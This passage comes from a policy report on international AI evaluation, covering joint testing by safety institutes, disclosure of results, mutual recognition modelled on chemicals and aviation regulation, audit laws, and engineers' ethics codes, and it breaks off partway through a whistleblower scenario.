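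Privacy raises similar problems. Graders in the third exercise debated whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and the answer depends partly on medical ethics, which vary between countries.

The same problem affects tests for much worse harms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere may help an attacker in a country with few controls on biological materials. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends checking a judge model separately in each language and publishing results by language instead of one overall score. It also favours tests that native speakers write from scratch, because a translated English test can miss harms that have no English equivalent.

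The institutes could publish one score for prompts that every participant considers harmful, such as a request for help with murder, and another for prompts on which national law differs, such as one involving "The Waste Land". Separate scores would let each country apply its own law.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has turned some of these lessons into a guide for third-party evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that software or a judge model grades. Evaluators should first decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure, then choose a benchmark and check that it measures this. After a few small trial runs, they run the full test, read transcripts and report the uncertainty.

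Much of the guide is about record-keeping. Evaluators should note the model's version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the temperature, whether safeguards were on, and the number of attempts. They should keep the full logs of the model and the judge, and compare the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample. With such records, the three institutes in the pilot could have found out much sooner why their maths scores differed.

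The guide also warns against tuning prompts on the questions that produce the final score. It suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, then using 70% to 80% of the items to improve the prompts and the other 20% to 30% for the result. With only 156 tasks, this would leave 31 to 47 for the result, and the confidence interval around a 46% pass rate would widen from 8 points either way to between 14 and 18. The guide says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. For small benchmarks, it would be better to tune the prompts on a different set of questions.

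The guide's scope is narrow. It leaves out:

- agents, although it says many of its practices also apply to them
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift, meaning how much a model helps a person do something compared with, say, an internet search
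- assessments that need an expert in the field, and tests in open-ended, real-world settings
- how to build a new test
- how to interpret the results

Of the Network's exercises, only the 2024 pilot falls clearly within the guide's scope. The second tested refusals and jailbreaks, and the third tested agents, which AISI says will get particular attention in the next round of guidance. The omission that matters most to governments is how to judge whether a result is acceptable. For example, if an institute finds that a model can answer 60% of a set of questions about cyberattacks, the guide doesn't help it decide whether 60% is too many.

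### The new name and the missing Americans

The Network first met in San Francisco and took its new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts that the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the American institute's name earlier that year. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the governments confirmed that the Network's mandate had changed as well as its name. The July 2026 guide fits the new mandate because it is mainly about measuring what models can do. But the 2024 pilot was about that too, so the change is less abrupt than the new name suggests.

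The reports on the second and third exercises list every member of the Network except the United States as a participant, and neither explains why. The United States remained in the Network. It hosted the San Diego meeting, the third exercise used its institute's version of Cybench, and the 2026 guide builds on a document from NIST, the institute's parent agency. But the pilot is the only one of the three exercises in which American testers are known to have taken part, so the other members have little experience of joint testing with the country that has the most developers.

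NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says American participation in the Network should promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims are compatible with shared methods for counting errors but could make it harder to agree on which answers are harmful. The United Kingdom is coordinating the Network in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

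### How much evaluators should disclose

The Network's institutes have been cautious about naming models. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't say which one scored 73.7%, and Seah and colleagues identify models only by letters. This caution suits an exercise about methods, and it may make companies and governments more willing to take part. But a hospital choosing software can't use the finding that "Model B" failed three quarters of its tasks, because it can't tell which model that is.

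*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's institute published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they safely can, including the model's version and settings, the method, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. It also recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every result. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

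The strongest reason to withhold material is that some of it is dangerous, such as the answers in a test on weapons or a full account of a successful jailbreak. ISED therefore distinguishes three audiences. The public would get a general description, trusted governments and institutes could see more under controls, and the developer may need the details to fix the problem. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) similarly proposes that the British and American institutes, which both have leading developers in their countries, share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

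Harmless questions can also lose their value once they are public, because developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not. The prompts from the second exercise are on a public website. If the institutes used them again in 2027, scores might rise only because the models had seen the prompts before. ISED suggests keeping some questions private and comparing the scores. A model that gets 90% on the public questions and 70% on equally difficult private ones has probably trained on the public set. Developers can also generate thousands of similar questions from the published ones, so ISED thinks evaluators would have to keep a large share of a test private to protect it.

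But hidden questions are harder for outsiders to check, and the joint exercises found plenty of mistakes, from a wrong file name to a token limit that lowered Singapore's score by several points. An institute in another country could review the hidden questions in confidence. This would work for questions about school maths, but perhaps not for those about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum warns that export controls may restrict which foreigners can see weapons questions, even if those people are needed to translate them.

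## Accepting another country's evaluation

Suppose Singapore's AI safety institute tests the recruitment tool from the job applicant's case and finds that it ranks applicants with Kenyan and German names alike. A German regulator could review the method and agree that its own staff would have got the same results, but still ignore them and order the test again. The joint exercises have made some results comparable, but a result is accepted only when a second government commits to using it in place of its own test.

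Governments hesitate to accept another country's evaluation for reasons that have little to do with statistics. If an AI tool tested by an institute in Singapore turns out to discriminate, the German regulator has to answer for it in Germany but cannot inspect or punish the institute. The regulator also may not know who paid for the test, or whether German employers use the version that the institute tested.

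A government can accept another government's data and draw its own conclusion, or it can accept the conclusion as well. Chemicals regulators mostly accept only the data. Aviation regulators had moved towards accepting each other's conclusions until two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

### The steps to mutual recognition

Countries first need a common method, detailed enough that two competent teams would run the same test. For the recruitment tool, the method would specify the names, the sample applications, the number of runs and the gap in rankings that counts as a failure. The Network's guide covers part of this for automated tests, but not how to interpret the results.

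A country that accepts another country's evaluation needs the testers to be competent and independent. Competent testers know how to test models and understand the subject, such as employment law or biology. Independence is mostly about money, since a tester who hopes for another contract from the developer has a reason to be lenient. Governments could limit how much of a tester's income comes from one developer, or choose the tester themselves.

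Someone then has to check the testers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for timber, where more than 40 organisations certify forests and wood under the Forest Stewardship Council's standards and a single accreditation body oversees them all.

Testers need access to the version of the model that people use. A developer might give them one with stricter safeguards than its customers get. With an open-weight model, testers can compare the hash of their file with that of the deployed one. With a hosted model, they could buy access as ordinary customers and check whether that version behaves like the copy they tested.

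Each country needs a right to refuse another country's evaluation or to withdraw its acceptance later. If that right has no limits, a government could use it to protect its own companies from foreign rivals. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, forbids duplicate testing within its certification scheme partly to prevent such protectionism. AI regulators could allow a country to refuse immediately if it sees a danger, but require it to publish its evidence soon afterwards.

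### Chemicals regulators accept the data

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system meets most of these conditions for chemicals. Under a 1981 decision, member governments must accept safety data from another country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. A 1989 decision set out how governments recognise each other's checks on laboratories, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021).

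The guidelines describe the tests, and the laboratory principles cover how a laboratory works, including the layout of its rooms, the calibration of equipment and the archiving of results. National authorities inspect the laboratories and audit individual studies, and teams from other countries periodically evaluate those authorities. Inspections are needed because laboratories can fabricate results. The United States issued its own laboratory rules in 1978, after officials found that a large testing company, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, had done so.

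All 38 OECD members take part, and countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. Seven of these are full members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The OECD describes Argentina's full membership as covering only some types of product, so a country can join for the fields where its inspections are good enough.

Governments need only accept the data "for assessment purposes", according to the highlights of the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. Two governments can read the same pesticide study and reach opposite decisions, perhaps because one country has more rivers near its farms. The system therefore saves laboratory work without requiring countries to agree on how much risk is tolerable.

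The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* credits the system with saving about €309 million a year. However, the full cost study shows that this figure covers the OECD's whole environment, health and safety programme, including shared reviews of pesticides. It is also an estimate. Most of it comes from pesticides, and the calculation is simple:

- Companies test about 11 new pesticides a year, at €21.5 million each, for a total of €236.5 million.
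- They sell each one in 3.5 world regions on average, so 2.5 regions rely on data from elsewhere.
- Without the system, each of those regions would refuse an assumed 35% of the data.
- The avoided cost is 236.5 × 2.5 × 0.35, or about €207 million.

The 35% comes from surveys of the industries that benefit, although the OECD considers it conservative. If regions would refuse only 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million. That is still seven times the entire programme's annual cost of €8.4 million, so the case for the system does not depend on the exact percentage. The OECD also estimates that companies use about 32,700 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals.

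AI regulators could copy how pesticide regulators share test data but make their own decisions. Germany could accept Singapore's figures on the recruitment tool and still apply its own law to them. This would be harder with AI because a model, unlike a pesticide's formula, may change from one year to the next.

### Aviation regulators accepted the judgement

A safety agreement between the European Union and the United States took effect in May 2011. Patrick Ky, head of the European regulator EASA, told the European Parliament that under this agreement EASA had become less and less involved in projects that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021).

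The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which could push its nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that when EASA validated the aircraft, nobody had adequately pointed out to it that MCAS was new or critical.

An international panel found that the FAA had an "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and only "limited involvement" in overseeing it (Polek, 2019, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*). AVweb's *Review Panel* adds that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification work to Boeing, though the panel considered delegation safe if the regulator stays engaged. EASA had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so Boeing's mistake got past both regulators.

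Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. China and EASA could act before the FAA because, according to Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX*, the FAA's decisions bind only airlines under its jurisdiction.

EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review. It flew its own tests, audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, and looked well beyond MCAS. It found that damage to a single bundle of wires could also move the stabiliser, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, without any command from the pilots. The original certification should have ruled this out. For one type of failure, however, EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

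EASA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX annoyed Boeing and some American officials, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021). EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Relations have since recovered, and Shepardson reports for Reuters that the two agencies are preparing an agreement to share data on certification and risk.

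A regulator that accepts a foreign evaluation of an AI system should therefore ask for the result and a list of what is new in the system, what could do serious harm if it failed, and which parts the developer tested itself. It should also repeat a few randomly chosen evaluations in full each year, because EASA found the wiring fault only by checking something nobody had told it to check.

### Outside checks on AI in 2026

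| Scheme | What outsiders check | Is it compulsory? | Does it recognise foreign work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The most serious risks of the most capable models | For companies that sign | Foreign evaluators may qualify, but no foreign government's result counts automatically |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | No | Often between certifiers, but governments need not accept the certificate |
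| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether a large developer keeps to the law and its own safety framework | Yes, from 2028 | Apparently not |
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Whether AI systems comply with state law | Not for frontier developers | Apparently not |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | A developer's safety work, from the inside | No | No |

Signatories to the EU Code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which would help a foreign regulator check them. Evaluators do not have to be European, but the company chooses them.

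Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets the EU authorise foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. No such agreement for AI seems to be in force. An agreement would not help the Singapore firm much anyway, because the Act lets makers of recruitment tools assess their own products.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, including who is responsible for risks and how staff record decisions. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify organisations against it. Bodies that accredit certifiers in different countries have long recognised each other's work in many fields, so a certificate can be useful abroad. But it shows that a company has a sound process and does not show that a particular model is safe. The EU has commissioned a separate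 quality-management standard for the AI Act.

Illinois goes furthest in compelling companies to undergo audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under the law, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law also sets rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The report must state whether the developer complied and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026).

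*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor mainly compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own safety framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. A German regulator would learn from the audit report that the company had followed its own framework, but not whether its model met any German standard.

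California has regulated the auditors themselves. In September 2026 the governor signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, and SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law (CIO Dive reports both). California still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, but the register could be useful abroad because a foreign regulator could look up who did an evaluation and which standards they had to meet.

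The US federal government relies on companies' promises. The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for an external auditor at each company. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive has also pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Embedded evaluators could provide better access to the deployed version than any of the laws, since they could watch a model change from week to week. But they work under terms the company sets, and a foreign regulator has no right to their findings.

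None of these schemes appears to oblige one government to accept an evaluation done for another. There are some calls for such a duty. For example, United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* recommends that governments work towards mutual recognition of core safety standards.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a broader form of recognition, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions (countries or blocs with their own regulator). It would examine whether each jurisdiction had adopted minimum standards for AI and could enforce them. National regulators would still inspect the companies.

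The organisation could require each country to license the development and deployment of frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The proposed threshold for models is 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the figure in California's SB 53, and is expected to change over time. Data centres might need a licence if they have more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and they could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

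Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to get certified. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. Aviation already has a similar system, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' safety oversight and the FAA can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short.

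In the strictest version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. The restrictions would then apply by default to any country that broke the agreement, and governments would have to act together to stop them. Normally, governments have to find the political will to punish a violation, and each would rather leave it to someone else.

### Enforcement, exclusion and capture

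Enforcement is the most serious difficulty, because customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a shoe, whereas they can see which airline owns an aircraft. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. They also accept that the strict version could collapse if a few large markets left. In response, they propose starting with a small group of willing countries, and cite research finding that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims. That finding may partly reflect which subjects countries agree to link to trade.

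The trade threat would also work better against some countries than others. If the United States stayed out, its partners would have to ban goods made with the world's most widely used models, which would probably hurt them more than the Americans. A small country with one ambitious AI company would have far more to lose from such a ban. Pressure on small countries would still help with goals such as securing model weights, where the outcome depends on the country with the weakest protections.

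Poorer countries might be shut out because they cannot afford a regulator, even if their companies are safe. Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* argues that they first need basics such as a well-funded regulator and trained civil servants. The tests may not suit them either. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) warns that toxicity benchmarks developed in the West may miss hateful speech in many developing countries. TWAILR's *TWAILing AI Governance* argues more broadly that AI governance often reflects the interests of powerful countries and sidelines the rest.

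Trager and colleagues reply that the organisation could inspect companies on behalf of any country that asked, which would be cheaper than building an agency. It could also send experts to train local staff. For example, after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan's aviation oversight, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff on site until the country had resolved a significant safety concern. Trager and colleagues also want countries without frontier developers to have board seats.

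This would help a country become certified but would not protect its exporters from the import rules. A Kenyan clothing company that designed its products with a free model from an uncertified country could lose its European customers, even if Kenya were certified. A rule limited to AI products and services would avoid most of this harm but would also weaken the threat.

The organisation could be captured, meaning that it ends up serving the companies it is supposed to oversee. It would need their expertise to write standards, and companies have shown that they can influence rules. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but the final law dropped it after negotiations in which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights saw heavy industry influence. Trager and colleagues call capture an "ever-present concern". They point to the Forest Stewardship Council,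 where environmental, social and economic groups have equal voting power, so business cannot outvote the other two.

Governments might also use the organisation to learn foreign companies' secrets. The proposal guards against this by leaving inspections to national regulators, but that recreates the arrangement that failed with the 737 MAX, in which a government judged its own leading manufacturer and other countries relied on its judgement. Trager and colleagues would also let countries assess each other's oversight themselves, as the FAA does. These assessments would be more convincing if the assessors could also test a sample of the models that the foreign regulator had approved.

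### When the model changes every week

A certificate describes a product at one moment. If a full evaluation takes six weeks and the developer updates its model weekly, the certificate is about six versions out of date when it is issued. At that rate, Illinois's annual audit would cover about 52 versions.

Aviation's procedure for certifying modified products failed with the 737 MAX. The FAA certified the plane as a changed version of a 1967 aircraft, so only the changed parts and the areas they affected needed a fresh assessment. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the full report of the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the procedure handled individual changes effectively but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. During development, the flight control function MCAS had grown from fairly harmless to much more aggressive.

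Small changes to a model can add up. Suppose a regulator allows any update that lowers the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by less than one percentage point. Ten updates that each lowered the rate by 0.8 points would all pass, and the rate would fall from 95% to 87%. If testers instead compared each update with the last version they had fully evaluated, the second update would fail because the total drop would be 1.6 points.

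*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) suggests building certificates around governance criteria that stay relevant, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical criteria as the technology changes. Such a certificate lasts longer, but a hospital cannot use it to determine whether the current version of an AI system is safe.

Regulators could combine a certificate for how the developer manages updates with a full evaluation of each major version. Every smaller update would have to pass a short automated test with questions that the developer has not seen. A new tool, a change to the safeguards or a poor result would trigger another full evaluation. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model without telling the tester, and every country that had accepted it would need to be told the same day.

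## Aligning ethics codes and professional norms

A government that accepts a foreign certificate for an AI system relies on the developer's engineers to tell the tester when they change the model. Inspectors don't watch the engineers constantly, so whether they report changes depends a good deal on what they expect of themselves and each other. Principles for states set goals for government policy, codes for organisations list what a company should do, and professional codes set duties for individuals. An engineer can breach her duties even if her employer and government have met theirs.

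### UNESCO's principles for states

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. Much of it is general, but a few passages are specific. Under these, governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and should generally not leave life-and-death decisions to it. People should also be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to make their case to a designated staff member who can correct it.

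States apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, therefore overstates the Recommendation's force by saying that it "commits" all 194 members.

UNESCO follows up with readiness assessments, in which a local team examines a country's laws, institutions, economy, education and infrastructure. India's assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*. *UNESCO giới thiệu ba công cụ mới về đạo đức AI*, in the Vietnamese newspaper TG&VN, reports that by September 2026, 58 countries were using the method and UNESCO had published an analysis of 55 national reports. A new version of the method focuses more on women and people with disabilities.

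These assessments examine whether a government is prepared, not whether a particular AI system treats people fairly. Kenya, for example, could learn a lot about its ministries from one, but very little about a Californian company whose model its citizens use. Governments also help write the assessments, as India's AI programme did. Most of the countries UNESCO has worked with are in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, so the assessments cover few of the countries that build the most capable models.

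### The Hiroshima code for companies

The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI lists 11 actions, and the OECD asks companies to report on how they carry them out. Companies answer questions about risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, marking AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports from the first round, which opened in February 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reported, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

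The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy them. In the recruitment case, the Californian developer, the Singapore firm and the German employer would each answer the questions for its role. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not on the list, but they could still have reported without a pledge because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

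The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again every year. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD stresses that a listing is not a certificate.

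The OECD can remove a company that gave false information or acted against its own report. It would have grounds to do so if, for example, a company reported that it warns governments promptly and then waited four weeks, as OpenAI did after it discovered the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. But the rules don't assign anyone to look for such contradictions.

Companies that took part told Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that reporting had benefited them internally, though this is their own account. A stronger reason to value the reports is that they are public, so a customer, journalist or former employee can compare them with what the company does. In the United States, a false public claim about safety may also count as a deceptive business practice, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against.

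### Duties of individual engineers

The two best-known codes for individuals come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which revised its code in 2018, and the IEEE, a society of electrical and computer engineers, which did so in 2020. Both societies have members worldwide, so their codes apply across borders without a treaty.

Under the ACM code, a member who sees signs that a system might cause harm has to report them. If managers do nothing, she may need to blow the whistle, but she should assess the facts carefully first because a mistaken alarm can do harm too. She may reveal confidential evidence of a breach of the law or the code, but only to "appropriate authorities". IEEE members promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". Neither code limits "the public" to the engineer's own country, but neither specifies which authority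 is appropriate when the engineer is in California and the people in danger are in Kenya.

Both societies can expel a member who breaks the code. An expelled ACM member can keep writing software, whereas a doctor who loses her licence can no longer practise.

### China's ethics reviews

China has made ethics review a legal procedure. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which ten bodies issued, covers research in general. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it. Trial rules specifically for AI followed in 2026. GMT8 Press' *Ethics requirements should be integrated throughout the entire process* reproduces the official notice, which ten agencies signed on 20 March and released on 2 April.

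Companies, universities and other organisations that work on AI must set up their own ethics committees. A committee has at least seven members, some from outside the organisation, and between them they must know AI, ethics and law. An unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* sets out the steps:

1. The head of a project that may raise ethical risks applies to the committee with a technical plan, the sources of the data, the groups of people likely to be affected, and a plan for emergencies. An organisation without a suitable committee uses an outside service centre.
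2. The committee decides within 30 days whether to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it.
3. For three kinds of project, experts chosen by the authorities then check the committee's decision. These are systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at risk.
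4. The committee reviews approved projects at least once a year, or every six months for those three kinds. It can suspend or stop them.

The expert check may be unnecessary if another regime, such as the registration of generative AI services, already makes ethics a condition of approval. Many public chatbots could therefore be exempt.

The AI rules set no fines, and Article 32 refers instead to laws on cybersecurity, data, privacy and scientific progress. The privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a year's turnover for serious breaches, but a company that skipped its ethics review may have handled personal data properly and so not be liable under that law. Under the 2023 rules, organisations are mainly responsible for investigating their own violations, so the organisation that employs the ethics committee may also decide whether anyone is punished.

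| Code | Who checks | What needs approval | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Governments, with UNESCO's help | Nothing, though it recommends ethics review of some clinical AI | Nothing |
| Hiroshima code | OECD staff, for completeness only | Nothing | Removal from the OECD's list |
| ACM and IEEE codes | The society, usually after a complaint | Nothing | Expulsion at most |
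| China's AI ethics rules | The organisation's committee or a service centre, and outside experts for some projects | AI research and development in China that may raise ethical risks | Suspension of the project, and penalties under other laws |

The Chinese rules apply where an AI system is developed, not where it is used. A committee in Hangzhou would have to review a risky medical chatbot developed there even if all its users were in Kenya, but the rules do not require it to consult anyone in Kenya. The 2023 rules are stricter about joint research. A project with foreign partners must also pass any ethics review the partners' countries require.

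### The same words for different duties

All of these codes mention fairness or something close to it. Under UNESCO's version, rich countries owe "solidarity" to poorer ones and people should have access to AI in their own languages, so a recruitment tool that ranked everyone impartially but worked only in English would fall short. The Chinese committees look for bias and also for "algorithmic exploitation", which Geopolitechs relates to ride-hailing and food delivery. A delivery app that set impossible deadlines for every courier might fail a Chinese review even though it discriminated against nobody. The ACM code deals mainly with discrimination and access, so an engineer could follow it without ever asking about the deadlines.

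Requirements for human oversight vary just as much. UNESCO accepts that people may hand some decisions to a machine as long as a person or company remains responsible. Chinese committees ask whether users can control the system and intervene. China's May 2026 policy on AI agents goes further and calls for users to keep the final decision, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But the user of a recruitment tool is the employer, so a manager can keep the final decision and still accept every ranking, which leaves the applicant no better off.

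The review may also protect interests that other countries do not want to protect. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the committees' task as ensuring that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order". Committees in Shanghai and Berlin could apply the same rule against harm to "public order" and reach opposite conclusions about a chatbot that criticises the government.

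Governments could get around some of these differences by agreeing on actions instead of words. For recruitment software, they could specify that a trained person reads a random sample of the lowest-ranked applications each week and can reinstate them. Officials in Germany and China could both check whether that happened, even if they disagreed about what fairness means.

### Whether codes change what people do

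*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines also differed over what each principle meant, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Corrêa and colleagues (2023) later compared 200 documents and again found transparency the most common theme. Both studies counted what organisations wrote and did not measure what their staff do.

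In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that called for a decision, such as whether to report a problem at work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and found no significant difference between their choices and those of a control group.

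That result is discouraging but easy to overstate. The participants saw the code briefly and had nothing at stake, and the sample was fairly small. If each group had 84 people and half the control group chose the ethical option in some scenario, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 84), or about 8 percentage points. A single scenario could then reliably show an effect only if the code changed the choices of about 15% of people. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect from reading a code once, but weaker evidence about a code that an employer teaches and enforces for years.

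Research on business codes in general is mixed. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies. About 35% found that codes worked, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could backfire. Companies with a serious code often also have better managers, so even the favourable studies may overstate the code's effect.

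Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 across five continents for *It's about power*. These engineers could already identify ethical problems, from simple bugs to military uses of their work, but fear for their jobs or visas, or an employer with no reason to listen, often stopped them from fixing those problems. The participants were not a random sample, so the study can't establish how common this is. It does offer a plausible explanation for McNamara and colleagues' result, since a code mostly helps people recognise problems, and these engineers lacked the power to fix them.

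### What gives a norm some force

Training is the cheapest measure and probably the weakest on its own. It would help more if engineers spent more time rehearsing practical steps, such as whom to call at night and how to stop a release, and less time on lists of values.

Under a sign-off rule, a company cannot release a model until a named engineer has signed a statement that the tests are complete and the known dangers are acceptable. This gives the engineer some power, because she can refuse, and if she signs carelessly it is clear who did it. A manager may find someone more willing to sign, so the company should record every refusal and show it to its board or outside auditor.

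Licensing gives professional norms force in medicine, because a doctor who loses her licence can no longer earn a living as a doctor. Licensing has not become common in software. The American body that sets engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Employers rarely asked for the licence. Licensing would also be hard to apply across borders, since a Texas licence has no legal force for a team in Warsaw working on the same model.

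Publication rules can work quickly when people need to publish. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse reports of clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Between May and October of that year, the main American register grew from 13,153 to 22,714 trials. Researchers had known for years that they should register their trials, and they did so when their careers depended on it. AI conferences can impose similar conditions, and some already send papers to ethics reviewers. But a company can release a model on its own website without approval from any journal or conference.

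Discipline by professional societies would matter more if employers and auditors took it into account. For example, an Illinois auditor expelled for dishonesty could be barred from certifying AI companies. But none of these measures helps much if an engineer loses her job for reporting a danger.

### An engineer in California and patients in Kenya

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco finds that its chatbot gives the wrong dose of a common children's medicine when parents ask in Swahili, but the correct dose when they ask in English. Many parents in Kenya use the chatbot, and her manager wants to wait three months to fix it in the next version. The joint tests described earlier did find that models can behave differently from one language to another.

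She should start with a written report to her manager, with the test results attached. California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and only when they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. Overdoses that occur one child at a time would not count as a catastrophic risk, so the law probably doesn't protect her.

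California's general whistleblower law is more promising because it protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public authority about a suspected breach of state or federal law. If the company has advertised its chatbot as safe for medical questions, she could tell the FTC that the claim is deceptive. The law would not protect her if she reported only a breach of Kenyan law.

Officials in Nairobi most need the warning, but they are also the riskiest people for the worker to tell. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the recipients of a protected report, her contract almost certainly forbids her to share confidential information, and Kenya cannot order a Californian company to reinstate her if she is fired.

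Her position would be different elsewhere:

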